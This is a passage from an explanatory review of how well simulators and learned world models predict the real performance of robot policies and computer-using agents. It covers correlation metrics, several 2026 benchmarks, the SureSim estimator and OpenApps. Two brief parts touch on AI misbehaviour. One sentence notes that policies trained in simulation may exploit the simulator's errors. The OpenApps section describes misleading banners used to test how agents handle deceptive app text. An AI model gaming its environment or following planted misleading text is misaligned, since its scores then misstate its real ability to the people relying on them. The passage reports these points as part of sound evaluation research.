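The *Pearson correlation*, r, measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line. If xᵢ is the real score of policy i, yᵢ its simulated score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

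r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The *Spearman correlation*, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores.

The *mean maximum rank violation* measures how serious a simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each pair of policies, the violation is the difference between their real success rates if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. The measure is the average of each policy's largest violation. Lower is better.

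| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 |

In this example, the real scores differ from their average by 0.15, −0.05 and −0.10, and the simulated ones by 0.167, −0.133 and −0.033. The Pearson correlation is 0.035 / √(0.035 × 0.0467), or 0.87. The Spearman correlation is only 0.5 because B and C swap ranks in simulation. B and C each have a violation of 0.05, the difference between their real success rates, and A has none, so the average violation is 0.033.

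If B's real success rate were 0.75, the simulated ranking would contain the same error and the Spearman correlation would still be 0.5. The rank violation would rise to 0.133, because choosing C over B would now lower the real success rate by 20 percentage points.

None of these measures tests whether the simulated success rates match the real ones. A simulator that reported half of every real rate (0.40, 0.30 and 0.275) would still have perfect correlations and no rank violation.

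The ranking from real trials can also be wrong. In 20 trials each, B would succeed about 12 times and C about 11, and chance could easily reverse that order. Telling a success rate of 0.60 from one of 0.55 takes roughly 800 trials of each policy.

### SIMPLER and the simulators that followed

According to *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), SIMPLER, published in 2024, established this kind of check for robot arms. Its developers built simulated copies of real robot set-ups, used system identification to match the simulated arms' movements to the real ones, and edited images to make the scenes look real. They tested *vision-language-action* models, which are general robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models' rankings in simulation matched their real-world rankings well.

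*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested SIMPLER and two newer benchmarks with five newer models from the π and GR00T families. The team ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials on nine tabletop tasks, changing the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects. The table gives averages over the kinds of change each benchmark supports.

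| Benchmark | Spearman | Pearson | Rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER's poor result does not refute the 2024 findings, because its developers had matched it to different robots and tested older policies. A simulator's record applies only to the set-up and kind of policy it was checked with.

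The benchmarks also differed in which changes made the policies fail. On the real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changed layouts. REALM reproduced that order, but in VLA-Arena changed layouts hurt performance by far the most. The team suggests that simulator designers should check whether the same changes make policies fail in simulation and on real robots, as well as whether the images are realistic.

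Training each policy a little in REALM before the test raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 and halved the rank violation. This training adapts a policy to the simulator's images and camera positions, so its score depends more on its skill. Too much training could hide weaknesses, because a policy may memorize particular movements. The score also describes the adapted policy, not the original.

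*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested policies without first letting them practise in the simulator. Its software builds a simulated scene from one video of the real place. The tests covered five general models on four easier tasks, and three models, fine-tuned on real demonstrations, on three harder tasks. Over the seven tasks, the Pearson correlation averaged 0.911 and the rank violation 0.018. With the same policies, the correlation for PolaRiS, an earlier reconstruction system, was more than 0.59 lower. The comparison put PolaRiS at a disadvantage, because it does better when policies first practise briefly in its simulator.

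### Testing policies inside a learned simulator

A neural network trained on robot recordings can also serve as the test environment. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a video model on DROID, a large collection of recordings from one type of robot arm. Each test starts with the first camera images from a real episode. The policy chooses an action, the video model generates the next images, and this repeats for 30 seconds. A separate AI model, GPT-4o, then uses the generated video to score the policy's progress from 0 to 5.

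The video model sometimes makes an object vanish from the gripper. A judge that recorded only success or failure would count this as a failure of the policy. Jeon and colleagues therefore instructed GPT-4o to look for such errors in the view from the robot's wrist and to give the policy credit for its progress before they occurred.

One study ran eight published policies through 4,186 simulated episodes and compared the scores with the leaderboard of RoboArena, where a network of evaluators compares policies on real robots. The Pearson correlation was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation 0.970. When episodes were scored only as success or failure, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.922. The tests took about 100 hours on one high-end GPU, far less effort than thousands of real trials. RoboArena compares policies in pairs, so agreement with its leaderboard supports using the simulator to choose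 between policies but does not show that it predicts how often a policy will succeed.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real task scores in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. They trained their video models on about 600 recorded episodes per task, which took one person around six hours to collect. They tested four types of policy on four tasks, with 20 starting positions for each. Simulated and real scores rose together on every task, but the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of the four. A developer could use this simulator to find promising policies but would tend to slightly overestimate how well they work.

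### How a correlation can look better than the simulator is

With few policies, chance alone can produce a high correlation. If a simulator's scores are unrelated to real-world performance and are normally distributed, three policies will still give a correlation of 0.87 or more about one time in six. The chance of a correlation that high falls to about 3% with five policies and about 0.3% with eight. Each of Ranawaka and colleagues' harder tasks had only three policies, so the correlation for any one of them is weak evidence. High correlations on seven tasks are much harder to explain by chance.

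A wide spread of skill also raises the correlation. Let s be the standard deviation of the policies' real success rates, and suppose that the simulator adds an independent error with standard deviation e. The expected correlation is then about

r = s / √(s² + e²)

If the simulator is typically off by 0.10 and the policies range from very poor to excellent (s = 0.30), the correlation is 0.95. If the policies are all about equally good (s = 0.05), the correlation for the same simulator is 0.45. Wang and colleagues included half-trained versions of their policies, which widens the spread. This is a fair way to test whether a simulator can separate good policies from bad ones, but a developer usually has to choose between several good ones.

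In RoboWorld, Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images so that the robot appeared to be in a spacecraft, a mine tunnel or six other extreme places. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, although nobody had tested the policies in real places like these. A likely reason, again, is that some of the eight policies are better than others almost everywhere. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the video model predicts what would happen in a real mine.

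A narrow set of tests can also make a simulator seem better at predicting real results than it is. When only the wording of instructions changed, the five policies ranked in the same order in VLA-Arena as on real robots. When the lighting or image quality changed, the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings was zero.

Pooling results from easy and hard tasks can also make a simulator seem better at comparing methods than it is. Xiao and colleagues compared four methods of learning from human videos on four tasks and found a Pearson correlation of 0.894 between simulated and real success rates over all 16 combinations. In simulation, the methods succeeded on 57% to 82% of attempts at placing a mug on a plate, but on only 2% to 35% of attempts at putting a toy doughnut on a peg. The choice of task accounts for about 73% of the variation in the simulated success rates. If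 the real rates vary in a similar way, a simulator that gave every method the average score for each task would still reach a correlation of about 0.85.

*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) pools its results in a similar way. Its correlation of 0.91 covers four policies at four levels of difficulty, from familiar scenes to new scenes with new objects. Separate correlations for each task or level would show how well the simulator compares policies under the same conditions.

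These checks also used policies that learned mainly from demonstrations. A reinforcement learning policy trained in the simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, as Singh's robots apparently did. A simulator that correctly ranks policies trained elsewhere may therefore misrank policies trained in it.

### Estimating a real success rate with fewer real trials

Predicting how often a policy will succeed requires real trials of that policy, but simulation can reduce the number. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their method SureSim. It tests the policy in n + N situations in simulation and in n of them, chosen at random, in reality as well. With Yᵢ for the real score in situation i and fᵢ for the simulated one, the estimate is

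μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ

The first sum covers the n paired situations and measures the simulator's average error. The second covers all the simulated situations.

A city could simulate 520 days of traffic at the junction and run the controller on the real road on 20 of them, chosen at random. Suppose SUMO's average wait is 30 seconds over all 520 days. On the 20 paired days, drivers waited 41 seconds on average and SUMO predicted 33. SUMO's prediction was 8 seconds too low, so the city adds 8 to 30 and gets a corrected estimate of 38 seconds. Because the real days correct the simulator's error, the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is bad, though it is then less certain.

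Badithela and colleagues tried this with a robot arm that had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a toy tomato on a plate. To see how well it would handle other objects, they collected about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a three-dimensional model of each from a photograph. They then tested the arm from five starting positions, both in reality and in simulation.

The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72 across objects, but this was for one policy, so it does not measure how well the simulator ranks policies. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, SureSim gave a 90% confidence interval 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real tests alone. Matching that width with real tests alone would have taken roughly 80 objects, so SureSim saved more than 25% of the real trials.

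In a second test, Badithela and colleagues fine-tuned π₀, a general robot model, on seven objects and varied both the object and its starting position. With four starting positions, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59, and the method saved more than 20% of the real trials. One position was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation. When they left it out, without changing the policy or simulator, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the method saved no real trials, because most of the agreement had come from that position.

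SureSim helps only if the differences Yᵢ − fᵢ vary less than the real scores. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ², the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − r), which is below σ² only when the correlation r exceeds 0.5. More simulation can't make up for too few real trials, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the simulator's average error. When Badithela and colleagues simulated up to 50,000 extra cases, the interval stopped shrinking.

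The method's guarantee assumes that all situations come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, although the team removed object types that had no real counterpart, such as plates. A city that paired only dry summer days with a simulation of the whole year would break the same assumption, and the correction could be wrong for snow.

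### Varying the simulated apps for software agents

Software agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing also face environments that differ from their tests. Researchers usually test them in copies of existing websites or apps, and each copy looks the same every time. For *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) instead built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a map, whose appearance and content they could change. The program needs only one ordinary processor, so they could run many versions in parallel.

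Seven agents attempted fifteen easy tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. Each task ran in eight versions of the apps, which differed in features such as colours, font, language and the length of the descriptions. Some versions contained misleading text, such as a banner stating that the task was already complete. The program compared the final contents of the apps with the intended result, so an agent got no credit if it made the right change but also an unwanted one.

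Over more than 10,000 runs, most agents were fairly consistent within one version but much less so across versions. One small model, Kimi-VL, completed 63% of the tasks in its best version and 4% in its worst, excluding tasks it never completed. It had the most trouble with German text and misleading descriptions. Stronger agents varied less overall but could still fail at a particular task. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75% across versions, and GPT-4o's from 0% to 42%.

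Some causes were easy to miss. UI-TARS, an agent that works only from screenshots, did worse when the apps had a dark theme. A higher screen resolution usually improved its results, but worsened them with the dark theme. Qwen2.5-VL opened an app unrelated to the task in 3% of runs with the standard apps, and in 40 to 45% when the descriptions were long or adversarial.

Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so these success rates are out of date. The method is still useful because making changes that should not matter shows how far a score depends on the details of one test environment. Al Rafi and colleagues' traffic benchmark changes one feature of SUMO at a time for a similar reason. But the researchers chose the eight versions themselves and made some deliberately hostile, so the average over them is not the success rate a user would get. Estimating that rate would require testing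 the same agents on the same tasks in real apps, with each app weighted by how much people use it.
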